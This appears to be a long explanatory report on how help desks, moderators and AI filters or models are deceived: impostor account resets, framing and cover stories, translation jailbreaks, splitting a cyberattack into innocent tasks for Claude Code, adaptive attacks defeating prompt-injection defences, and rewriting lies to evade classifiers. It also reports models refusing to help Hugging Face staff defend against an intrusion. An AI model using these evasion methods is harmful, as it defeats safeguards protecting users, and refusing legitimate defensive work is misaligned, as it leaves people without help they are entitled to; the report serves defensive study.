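A trick can still do different amounts of damage depending on whether it fools a person or a model. A chatbot can repeat the same flaw across thousands of conversations, as happened at Instagram. A human help desk is slower, but its agents can skip an existing check, while working software applies it every time.

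### How much do warnings help?

Companies commonly respond to these attacks by training staff to be suspicious. The largest recent trials of such training concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal passwords or get someone to open a harmful link. Employers test staff with harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and gave groups of employees different kinds of training or none. Trained employees' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees'. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no significant difference.

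The content of the email mattered far more than the lesson. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but more than 30% clicked on one about the employer's holiday policy. The lesson may have done so little because most people spent a minute or less on it. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to be fooled later, but people who finish such lessons may already be more careful.

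A second trial, at an American financial technology company, had a similar result. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) followed 12,511 employees and found that training had no significant effect on how many people clicked or how many reported the phishing email. Click rates were 7% for easy lures and 15% for hard ones.

A reduction of 1.7 points does little against an attacker who needs only one success. If training lowers the share of employees who click from 10% to 8.3%, and the attacker emails 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls from about 88% to 82%.

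These trials measured clicks by employees whose main job is not detecting deception. Help-desk agents verify people as part of their job, so training might help them more. But the Clorox case gives some reason to doubt this. According to the complaint, a Cognizant team leader confirmed in February 2023, six months before the calls, that staff had been trained on the procedure.

Warnings have had more mixed results with models. The warning about scam websites described earlier improved three models' results by 25 percentage points, a much larger change than either phishing trial found, but warnings about disguised text and persuasion were less reliable.

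Timing explains some of the contrast between models and people. A model gets the warning with the task, while an employee may have been trained months before the email arrives. A fairer comparison would warn people as they decide. None of these studies gave people and models the same warning in the same way.

A warning that works in a first test may also fail once attackers adapt to it. In 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can distinguish that text from its instructions. In their tests it cut the success rate of hidden instructions from more than 50% to below 2%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting, against attacks that adapt to the defence. The attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although the original tests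 of most of these defences had found success rates close to zero. In the phishing trials, no attacker revised each message after a failure, so the trials may also overstate how safe trained employees are.

In any case, a warning can't supply missing information. Telling Meta's assistant to beware of impostors might have made it refuse more requests, but it would still have had to guess which ones came from the owners. (Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support had raised the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year, so refusing more requests would have had a cost.)

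### Checks that don't depend on the reviewer

A stronger check requires something the impostor doesn't have. Usually, the owner must confirm the request through a separate channel they registered earlier, such as an email address, a phone number or an app. If no confirmation arrives, the reviewer rejects the request without having to decide whether the story is convincing.

The Instagram attack is good evidence for this. Attackers could use the same flaw in the same assistant to get resets for accounts with and without two-factor authentication, but according to both Meta and the attackers, they could log in only to accounts without it. The extra login step stopped impostors even after the assistant and the email check had both let them through.

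The contact details must come from the platform's records, not from the person making the request. In the Instagram case, the system instead sent its link to an address the attacker had just supplied. A link sent to the address on file would have reached the real owner, who could have ignored it or reported it.

Clorox's fallback questions were weaker than checking identity through a separate channel, because an impostor might find out a manager's name or an employee's username. The emails that agents were supposed to send afterwards could reveal a fraud but not prevent it. The manager's copy was more useful, since an attacker with a new password might get into the employee's inbox before the employee did.

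For emergency data requests, the platform could telephone the police agency on a number it already holds or finds independently. An attacker who controls only an officer's email account can't answer that call. The check might take a few minutes in a large city and much longer for a small department at night, so platforms should agree on contacts with police forces in advance. Alice also recommends recording where requests come from, which could reveal that someone is using a familiar account from an unfamiliar place.

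Separate channels also cause trouble for honest users, many of whom contact support because they have lost access to the phone or email address on file. A platform can offer backup codes, let users register a second contact, or impose a waiting period and notify the old address during it. Each option leaves some owners locked out for longer, and an owner who no longer checks the old address won't see the notice.

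Attackers may also try to change where login codes are sent. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents reset employees' multifactor authentication and changed the phone numbers that received their codes. After such a change, a code sent to the number on file goes to the impostor. Software can prevent this by requiring confirmation through the old number before anyone, including a support agent or a chatbot, can register a new one.

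## Cover stories, coded language and divided requests

Confirming that someone owns an account with a login code doesn't reveal why they posted a Nazi speech or asked about a software flaw. To judge their purpose, a reviewer needs context, such as who is speaking, what they are replying to and what else they have done. A user can invent that context or leave it out. The reviewer can then misjudge the content even though every word is visible, unlike in the visual disguises described earlier.

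### Frames that the rules allow

Many platform rules make exceptions for education, news and art. YouTube first checks whether a video breaks a rule, and then whether it has enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context to stay up anyway. According to its public guidance, a video that quotes a call for racial violence is more likely to qualify if it condemns the call, and footage of fatal injuries is more likely to qualify if the credits show that actors performed it. For hate speech and graphic violence, this context has to be in the video or audio itself.

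Honest teachers need this guidance, but propagandists can also use it as a checklist. In *For Educational Purposes Only*, the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian organisation, describes three videos that set speeches by Hitler to rousing music and opened with disclaimers saying they were educational. Most of the comments praised Hitler, and some viewers joked about how educated they felt. OHPI raised the videos with YouTube's public policy staff, and YouTube replied that it had reviewed them and found no violation.

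Three videos chosen by campaigners can't show how often this works. OHPI also doesn't say who reviewed them, although after such a meeting it was probably a person. That person may have understood what the videos were for but decided that the disclaimer brought them within the wording of the exception, and so applied a bad rule correctly.

A disclaimer also becomes less informative as more people copy it:

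odds after seeing it = odds before × P(disclaimer | genuine) / P(disclaimer | propaganda)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of genuine history lessons and 10% of propaganda videos carry a disclaimer. A disclaimer then makes the odds that a video is genuine eight times higher. Once 80% of propaganda videos carry one too, a disclaimer no longer changes those odds for either a human or a model reviewer.

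YouTube allows no exception for some of the most dangerous material, such as instructions for building a bomb, so a cover story doesn't help there. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025) reports that new training materials expanded the exceptions for other material. Naidu's *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (2025) describes a later update that spelled them out across policies on hate speech, misinformation and other subjects.

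Meta's rules let users quote a slur to condemn it or report on it, and let them use one self-referentially or in an empowering way. When Meta removed an Instagram post that displayed Arabic slurs in order to reclaim them, the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on selected Meta decisions, called the removal a clear error. In *South Africa Slurs* (2022), the board upheld a removal because the post neither condemned the slur nor used it in an empowering way. The board has also said that users don't have to state their intention explicitly. Moderators therefore have to infer it, which protects honest users who don't explain themselves but can also let dishonest users exploit the exceptions.

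A claimed purpose affects some models more than others. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on cybersecurity tasks that ranged from explaining a software flaw to writing a working attack. It also tested five of the models on 50 of the tasks with a claimed purpose added: a lab assignment, defensive work, an authorised security test for a client, or a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of the risky requests when no purpose was stated and 20.8–50.6% when one was, depending on the claim. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request either way, but it helped with fewer of the safe ones when a purpose was claimed (37.0–50.7%, down from 53.4%).

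The other three models' answers changed little. For two of them, this is weak evidence of good judgment, because a cover story had little room to change their answers. In the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request for a demonstration or an attack, however low the risk, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 is a better example of resistance because it refused some requests and granted others.

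The results are also relevant to filters, because filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the refusals recorded for the commercial models in the main test. But ignoring claimed purposes can also block legitimate requests. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help its staff with the defence, so the staff switched to models they could run themselves.

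*DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write fallacious arguments. Refusal rates changed sharply with the framing of the request, but not with the claim under discussion. An educational frame nearly eliminated refusals, though the models then mostly labelled their output as examples of fallacies. Labelled examples are a reasonable response to a teacher, but someone with another purpose could delete the labels. The frames also varied the model's role and the output format, so the stated purpose may not explain all of the difference in refusals.

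False framing therefore probably works on both filters and human moderators wherever a rule makes allowances for context. A filter that ignores context avoids this weakness but raises false alarms. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues found that language models confused quoting harmful words with using them. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a small filter released in 2025 still flagged roughly 65% of posts that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it.

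### Coded words, emoji and slang

People who expect a filter to look for certain words often replace them, a practice known as algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) distinguishes algospeak from secret codes because people who use it want a broad audience to understand them. A moderator in that audience should therefore understand them too.

Moderators can miss even a notorious code. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a Brazilian video about footballers, and the other was a comment on an Irish anti-racism video. Meta's filter classified the Brazilian video as harmless and couldn't confidently identify the language of the comment, which was English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian video and 62 reported the comment. On appeal, human reviewers left both up, and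 Meta removed them only after the Board took the cases.

Meta's internal list of emojis that can dehumanise people includes the monkey, so the reviewers had guidance on this code. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance, and problems with language and tools. The filter also failed partly because Meta deliberately sets its filters to prioritise explicit hate, to limit false alarms. Meta now uses large language models to recheck some decisions, but mainly on content it has already flagged for removal, so this would catch few posts like these.

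A ban on the emoji wouldn't work either. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts that used it, and most accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. Some people used it to discuss racism they had encountered, and others, apparently Black users, used it to refer to themselves.

Catching less familiar codes depends more on what the reviewer knows. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes French internet users who sarcastically use the name of a European nationality to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o mini took the word literally and explained one such post as a price comparison. The paper suggests that a person who didn't know the code would probably do the same, which is plausible but untested. Knowledge can help a model as well. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, cites a 2023 experiment in which a language model decoded antisemitic terms better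 when the prompt included cues such as a definition of coded language.

Reclaimed slurs are the reverse problem, because an outsider may see abuse where community members see affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) asked eight systems whether 300 posts used a slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way, and compared the answers with the majority view of community members. The systems' agreement scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with definitions added to the prompt.

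Definitions didn't clearly help overall, and they made two models worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved substantially on the measure the researchers used, but it became more lenient toward derogatory posts, so it would probably miss more real abuse. Most of the systems are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The community members themselves often disagreed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, who collected the labels from 21 people, report agreement of only 0.06 to 0.21 on a similar scale, depending on the slur. If r is the typical agreement between two annotators, the reliability of five annotators' pooled judgment is roughly

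R = 5r / (1 + 4r)

which gives 0.24 to 0.57. Even a system that understood the community perfectly would correlate with such labels at only about √R, or 0.5 to 0.75. The models' poor scores are therefore partly the fault of the labels, although most fell well short even of this ceiling.

People outside a community read some of its posts differently from insiders. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), outsiders saw more disgust than insiders did in posts written in strongly marked African American English, and less of the other emotions. Context can narrow such gaps. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

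People and models can also make the same mistake because they apply the same list of slurs. In the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, Meta's software removed a comment containing a word that Meta had listed as an ethnic slur, and a moderator upheld the removal. By then many Kenyans were using the word to mock blind political loyalty. Meta took it off the list only after the Board asked about it.

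Coded language can thus fool both the moderator and the filter when neither recognizes the code, but only one of them when the other does. Meta says its newer AI can adapt quickly to code words, emoji and the slang of small subcultures, but the company has published no error rates for this.

### One quotation in two threads

Knowing what a slur means may not be enough to judge a post that quotes one. Suppose a user replies to someone, "'Go home, [slur].' Remember that?"

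| What the reviewer sees | Likely meaning | Decision under Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Unclear | Remove, because the exceptions require a clear intention |
| The reply under a politician's claim never to have insulted migrants | Quotes the politician's own words to condemn them | Leave up |
| The reply under a woman's account of being insulted in the street | Repeats the insult to taunt her | Remove |

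A reviewer who sees only the reply has to treat both versions alike, so they either remove it and silence the critic or leave it up and miss the harassment. Their separation score on this pair is zero, as it was for support agents who couldn't tell impostors from owners. More training won't help unless the platform also shows them the thread.

Some evidence suggests that people judge a reply very differently when they can see the thread. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares two sets of labels for about 9,900 replies to news comments. Raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who also saw the comment above called 1.2% toxic. These were different raters, so the thread may not explain the whole difference.

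Claude Haiku 5.5 used the thread less well than the human raters did. Both saw the comment above each of these same replies, but with each level deeper in a conversation, the raters found slightly less toxicity (by 0.13 percentage points) and Haiku found more (by 1.92 points). One cause was the word "you". When judging comments alone, Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless ones without "you" and 51% of those that used it, or a related word such as "your", at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. A user who confronts someone about a slur will often write both the slur and "you", so a model that is more likely to flag comments containing "you" could easily flag the critic.

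Most detection systems still judge comments one at a time, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Giving them the rest of the thread doesn't reliably improve their judgments. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which extra context often made little difference or made results worse, although well-chosen context improved some scores by 2 to 6 points. A platform should test whether its filter uses the thread before relying on it to do so.

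A thread can also mislead a moderator. Someone with two accounts could write an innocent-looking post from one and reply with the taunt from the other. Someone who wants a critic punished could delete their own insult and report the critic's reply that quotes it. A moderator would need to see how the accounts are connected to notice the first trick, and to see deleted posts to notice the second.

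### Languages with few reviewers and little data

An ordinary post can escape review if neither the filter nor the moderator understands its language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems, including three recent filters built on language models, in eleven languages. Each system had to rank hateful posts without slurs or profanity above harmless posts that resembled hate. They compared the results with the accuracy of native speakers who had labelled the same material.

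On the separation measure, the results for four of the languages are:

| | Native speakers | Best filter |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.84 | 0.28 |

The filters' figures slightly overstate their performance, because they measure how well a filter ranks posts before anyone sets a cutoff for removal. A conventional toxicity classifier had the best result in Hindi, while the three recent filters each scored only 0.08. Using a larger filter helped considerably in nine of the languages but hardly at all in Arabic or in Hindi typed in Latin letters. The larger Qwen3Guard model missed 9% of the subtle hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in this form of Hindi.

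French was the exception because native speakers called 55% of the supposedly harmless posts hateful. Their low score probably reflects disagreement about the correct labels more than better performance by the filters. The three recent filters were also designed to judge requests to chatbots. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, so they have an interest in finding faults with existing ones.

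Chatbots have shown a similar gap. In 2023, harmful requests got past one widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time when translated into languages with little training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, found that models' failure rates against jailbreaks were more than seven times higher in such languages than in well-resourced ones. Because the review combines many studies, it can't show how large the gap is for the newest models.

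In the clearest case involving a human moderator, a fault in Meta's tools sent the Brazilian emoji video to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese, even though the language is widely spoken. Sabadin and colleagues also cite investigations in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where Facebook failed to stop incitement that harmed people, and where its systems served the affected communities' languages poorly. The Myanmar and Ethiopia cases don't separate moderators' errors from those of filters.

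Filters and moderators probably share gaps in many languages, because platforms train filters on moderators' decisions and a language with few moderators produces few labels. A filter that can't identify a post's language may also send it to the wrong moderator. But the Arabic and Hindi results suggest that when a competent native speaker sees the post, only the filter is fooled.

The number of languages a filter supports is a poor guide to how well it works in them. Meta says its newer AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. In the eleven-language test, the PolyGuard filter did little better than chance in Arabic and Hindi, although its training data included both.

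### Harm divided into harmless parts

A harmful project can also get through review if it is split into pieces. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming assistant. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (Fortune, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers posed as security testers and divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own.

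The attackers used a cover story and also divided their request, so we can't tell from this case how much each tactic contributed. Dividing a request differs from the gradual commitment described earlier, in which agreeing to one request makes the next easier to grant. Division works best on a reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier requests.

Even experts find it hard to judge how dangerous one part of a divided request is. Saebo and colleagues had three security researchers score minimal demonstrations of 430 software flaws from 1 to 4, based on how much more work an attacker would need to do to use them. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time, and agreed 82.4% of the time on whether the score fell in the safer or the riskier half of the scale. A moderator with less expertise and a few seconds per item would presumably do worse.

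The scores did reflect how much the demonstrations helped with an attack. The researchers gave two models the finished demonstrations and asked them to complete the attacks. With demonstrations from the riskiest level, DeepSeek completed 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without them, and MiMo V2.6 Pro completed 26, up from 21. The help increased sharply between levels 2 and 3. A filter could therefore reasonably block some parts of a divided attack, but it would have to let others through or refuse a lot of honest security work.

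Moderators face the same difficulty when they see one ticket at a time. Sabadin and colleagues describe research on chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children, which found that much of what the groomers wrote was praise, small talk and questions about the child's life. A request to keep a chat secret from a parent could come from a predator or from an older sibling planning a surprise. The help-desk calls to Clorox and the account takeover that Meta described also involved several events that each looked harmless separately.

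None of this research gave moderators and models the same divided request, both whole and in parts, so nobody has measured how far their weaknesses overlap. But if each part looks like an honest request, a person and a model who see only that part lack the same information. Both are then vulnerable because of how the platform divides up the work of review.

### Reviewing the account or the session

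The obvious remedy is to review everything a user did in one session, or everything an account has done over a longer period. Weak signs of harm can then add up. If each request is L times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, and the requests are independent, then after n requests

odds of an attacker = starting odds × Lⁿ

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as any other user to send each of a series of requests. After one request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.03%, which is too low to justify blocking them. After ten requests, it is about 86%. A reviewer who judges the ten requests separately would put the chance at 0.03% each time, however carefully they read.

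Real requests aren't independent, and a genuine security tester may send all ten. Reviewing an account can show that the requests belong to one project, but not that a client authorised it. To confirm that, the platform needs a check outside the conversation, such as asking the client through a contact the platform already has.

A person reviewing an account would also find a single timeline of logins, messages, targets and earlier reports much more useful than separate tickets. Software can assemble that timeline and pick out accounts for escalation, but most of the benefit is lost if the moderator sees only the latest item.

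Attackers can respond by spreading the parts across several accounts or platforms, or by waiting, since old records may be gone by the time anyone looks. In the Irish emoji case, Meta couldn't confirm whether it had warned the commenter, because it keeps such data for no more than 30 days. Keeping records longer and linking accounts would catch more divided attacks, but would also expose more of honest users' private conversations to review. One compromise would be to examine a wider history only when several weak signs of an attack have appeared.

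## Detecting lies

Many of the tricks described so far depend on a lie, such as a caller claiming to have lost a password or a propagandist claiming to be teaching history. A reviewer who could tell when people were lying would catch some of these tricks without any further check. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people detect lies, and researchers now give the same task to language models and to classifiers trained on examples of lies.

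### How often people get it right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research on 24,483 people who judged, without training or special aids, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

One explanation is that lying leaves few reliable signs. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak. Another is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested a third explanation, that people look for the wrong signs. They concluded that people's judgments mostly follow cues that do have some link with lying, and that the main problem is the weakness of those links.

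A short calculation shows what truth bias does. Suppose half of the statements are lies, as in most of these experiments. Let t be the share that people judge true, and let s be the separation score used earlier, counting lies as the violations. Then

accuracy on truths = t + s/2

accuracy on lies = (1 − t) + s/2

In Bond and DePaulo's data, people judged 57% of statements true. They judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, a separation of 8 percentage points. Adding half of that separation to the share of statements judged true gives 61% accuracy on truths, and adding it to the 43% judged false gives 47% on lies. With the same separation and no bias toward judging statements true, people would score 54% on both. If they judged 80% of statements true, they would score 84% on truths and 24% on lies, and the average would still be 54%.

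Truth bias explains why people misjudge lies more often than truths, but it hardly affects their overall accuracy. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, removing the bias would raise accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Weak cues better explain the 54% accuracy rate.

Experience doesn't seem to help much. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) note in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* that even professionals who routinely assess credibility are unreliable at it. Moderators probably are too, though none of this evidence comes from moderators.

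### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains truth bias with his truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. Levine writes in IAI's *When to believe lies* that people consciously think about honesty only when something triggers it, such as a speaker's motive to lie.

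This habit is sensible if most people are honest. When one statement in ten is a lie, a person can be right 90% of the time by believing everything. At the accuracy rates Bond and DePaulo found, people would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). Levine therefore warns that accuracy measured with one mix of truths and lies doesn't carry over to another.

When Levine and other researchers warned people that they might hear lies, truth bias fell but didn't disappear. The warned participants caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Suspicious support agents who can't verify a caller face the same trade-off.

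People don't always lean toward belief, either. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that participants were slightly more inclined to judge online news false than true. Levine could reply that years of warnings about fake news are a trigger. But if belief is the default and disbelief counts as evidence of a trigger, the theory can explain either result. To test it, researchers would have to specify the triggers in advance.

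Moderators have some reason to be suspicious, since their job is to look for violations. But a moderator checking a video for hate speech may still accept the poster's claim to be a teacher without much thought.

### Can a better method help?

The 54% figure describes people who listen or read and then give an opinion. Structured methods are much more accurate. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses in which trained raters were about 70% accurate when they scored statements against checklists of features such as the sensory detail that real memories tend to contain. Interviewers who made lying more mentally demanding reached 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

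These results are evidence against the idea that people can't detect lies, but they are less useful for moderation. Scoring statements by hand is slow, and researchers have often tested the methods on small samples, using the same statements to set the scoring and to measure its accuracy. A moderator also can't interview the person who wrote a post.

In a quicker method, people ignore honesty and rate only how detailed a statement is. This raised accuracy from 50–52% to 65–70% in the 2023 research that introduced it. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) found a much smaller benefit with a different set of stories. Its result converts to an accuracy of about 56%. Rating detail may be worth trying on long personal accounts, but many posts, true or false, are too short to contain much detail.

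### Language models asked to spot lies

To detect lies, researchers either ask a general language model whether a statement is a lie or train a classifier on statements already labelled as lies or truths. The two methods give very different results.

General models show truth bias too. The earliest ones judged 67–99% of statements true, according to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) collected 4,800 judgments from eight models. The reasoning models judged 59.3% of statements true on average and the others 71.0%, although the gap varied by model.

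In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) ran a larger test with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 statements from trials, hotel reviews, interviews about cheating and descriptions of friends. The researchers repeated the test under seven theories of deception, with and without passages from the academic literature, which made 39,200 judgments in total. The models were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of statements true, almost exactly the same as the human averages.

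The match is partly a coincidence, because a different choice of theories in the instructions would have produced a different average bias. Models judged 88% of statements true when they followed truth-default theory, but only 32% when they followed the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that others could check. Average accuracy under the seven theories stayed between 51% and 59%.

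A platform that uses such a model as a filter could catch many more lies by changing the model's instructions, but it would also flag many more honest people as liars. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Truth bias can also reverse. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports an experiment from Markowitz and Levine's 2025 research in which Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Its separation, the share of lies it called lies minus the share of truths it called lies, was 0.858 − 0.805 = 0.05. This is slightly below the human average of 0.08, so the 85.8% figure alone greatly overstates the model's ability to detect lies.

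Gemini's lie detection varied with the material, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. When people talked about their friends, Gemini judged 71.7% of statements true and was right 57.7% of the time. When people denied cheating under questioning, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. On interviews that human judges get right over 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic mix of liars and truth-tellers. A model that called nearly everyone a liar would score about that low if most of those interviewees were honest.

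### Classifiers trained on lies

Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 models from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Most were classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about one in seven was a large language model, usually one that researchers had only prompted. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical classifiers after the team adjusted for other differences between the studies.

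Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared two approaches on the same collections of written material. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, further on each collection, and gave GPT-4o only a few labelled examples with each question.

| Material | Trained RoBERTa | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Court testimony | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Descriptions of people the speaker likes or dislikes | 67.9% | 55.7% |
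| Hotel reviews | 88.1% | 74.5% |

Training helped a lot with the descriptions and the reviews. But a classifier trained on one collection can learn that collection's peculiarities. In the hotel data, the genuine reviews came from travel websites, and paid volunteers wrote the fake ones. A classifier could score well by distinguishing travellers from paid volunteers, and might then fail on a fake review written by a hotel owner. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the research reports used this dataset or a closely related one.

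Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, and such testing lowered predicted accuracy by about 5 points. In some studies, accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, so many of the labels may be wrong.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) give a more basic reason for doubt in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* They asked people to argue for a claim and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its author didn't believe the claim, even if the claim was true. Trained classifiers and prompted language models both detected deception at close to chance. The language models tended to treat factual correctness and personal opinions as signs of honesty, and larger models were still biased toward judging arguments honest. Asking them to reason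 step by step biased them toward judging arguments deceptive instead.

These results suggest that the 74.4% average depends partly on the kind of lie. A classifier may be able to tell an account of a remembered holiday from an invented one, but when someone argues insincerely for a true claim, the text may contain no sign of the insincerity.

Even 74.4% accuracy would be poor for deciding cases on a platform. If the error rates were equal for truths and lies, a classifier with that accuracy would mislabel about a quarter of honest users as liars. Loconte and colleagues also found that when 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one class, predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% achieved by labelling every statement as the more common class.

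### Rewriting a lie to get past a classifier

Someone who knows that a platform uses such a classifier can also rewrite a lie to get past it. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues compared how well people and a language model do this against a single classifier, which correctly judged 78% of personal stories. Some stories described events the writers remembered, and others were invented from a short summary of someone else's experience.

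The researchers chose stories that the classifier had classified correctly with high confidence. People and Meta's Llama 3.3 each tried to reverse the classification without changing the story's meaning. They could make up to ten attempts per story and received the classifier's result after each one. The researchers call each series of attempts an attack sequence.

They began with 330 sequences from people and 330 from Llama. They excluded 52 of Llama's because a rewrite was too short, 37 by people who failed attention checks, and the 70 remaining human sequences that other participants rated as least faithful to the story. That left 501 sequences, 223 from people and 278 from Llama:

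| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that looked deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama also needed fewer attempts to reach its best result on lies, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.2 for people. But people weakened the classifier more overall because they could make lies look true and truths look false. The classifier's score for ranking truths above lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after human rewrites and to 0.77 after Llama's.

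People changed their language in opposite directions to make a story seem true or false, broadly as theories of deception predict. Llama made stories sound more like real memories in both cases. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest and helpful represent poorly how liars write. This explanation is a guess, and a different model or more detailed instructions might do better.

Even when the researchers asked Llama only to paraphrase, 35.4% of lies passed as truth after one rewrite, compared with 53.8% when they asked it to make the lies look true. A person who uses a chatbot to tidy up a false story could therefore fool this classifier by accident. Some of the 35.4% may be a statistical effect, because the researchers started with stories on which the classifier was unusually confident, and almost any change would tend to lower its confidence.

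Only the first row of the table matters much to someone trying to evade moderation, and in that row the language model has a large advantage. But the experiment covers one classifier and one kind of story, and the writers of the invented stories had little at stake.

### Do the same rewrites fool people?

Pfründer and colleagues tested who can fool a machine by rewriting stories. They didn't ask human judges whether the rewritten stories were true, so their results can't show whether the same rewrites fool people.

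Rewriting lies to look truthful can fool both people and some machines. The best available evidence comes from the two experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used stories from the same collection. In the first, 981 people judged original stories or versions in which GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the lies. People who rated honesty directly couldn't tell the original lies from the truths. After a simple rewrite, they did slightly worse than chance, rating the lies 6.3 out of 10 for truthfulness and the truths 5.9. The same rewrites lowered a trained language model's accuracy from 78% to 71% but didn't affect a simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases.

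In the second experiment, GPT-4o aimed some rewrites at people and others at the simpler classifier. This time 302 people rated only how detailed the stories were. The human figures below are approximate conversions from the differences between their ratings:

| Rewrites aimed at | People's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 63% |
| The classifier | 57% | 51% |

Each set of rewrites reduced its target's accuracy to chance and left the other judge about as accurate as it had been on the original stories. To fool both in this test, an attacker would have needed a rewrite aimed at both, which the researchers didn't try.

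But the people in the second experiment did better than chance only because they had a method. A moderator who relies on an impression may miss even the original lie. A rewrite could then get past both the classifier and the moderator, even if it only made the lie harder for the classifier to detect.

It is hard to say whether Llama's rewrites would fool people. They were aimed at a classifier, so they might not fool people who rate detail. But they also sounded more like real memories, and people may respond to that too.

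### Judging whether a profile is real

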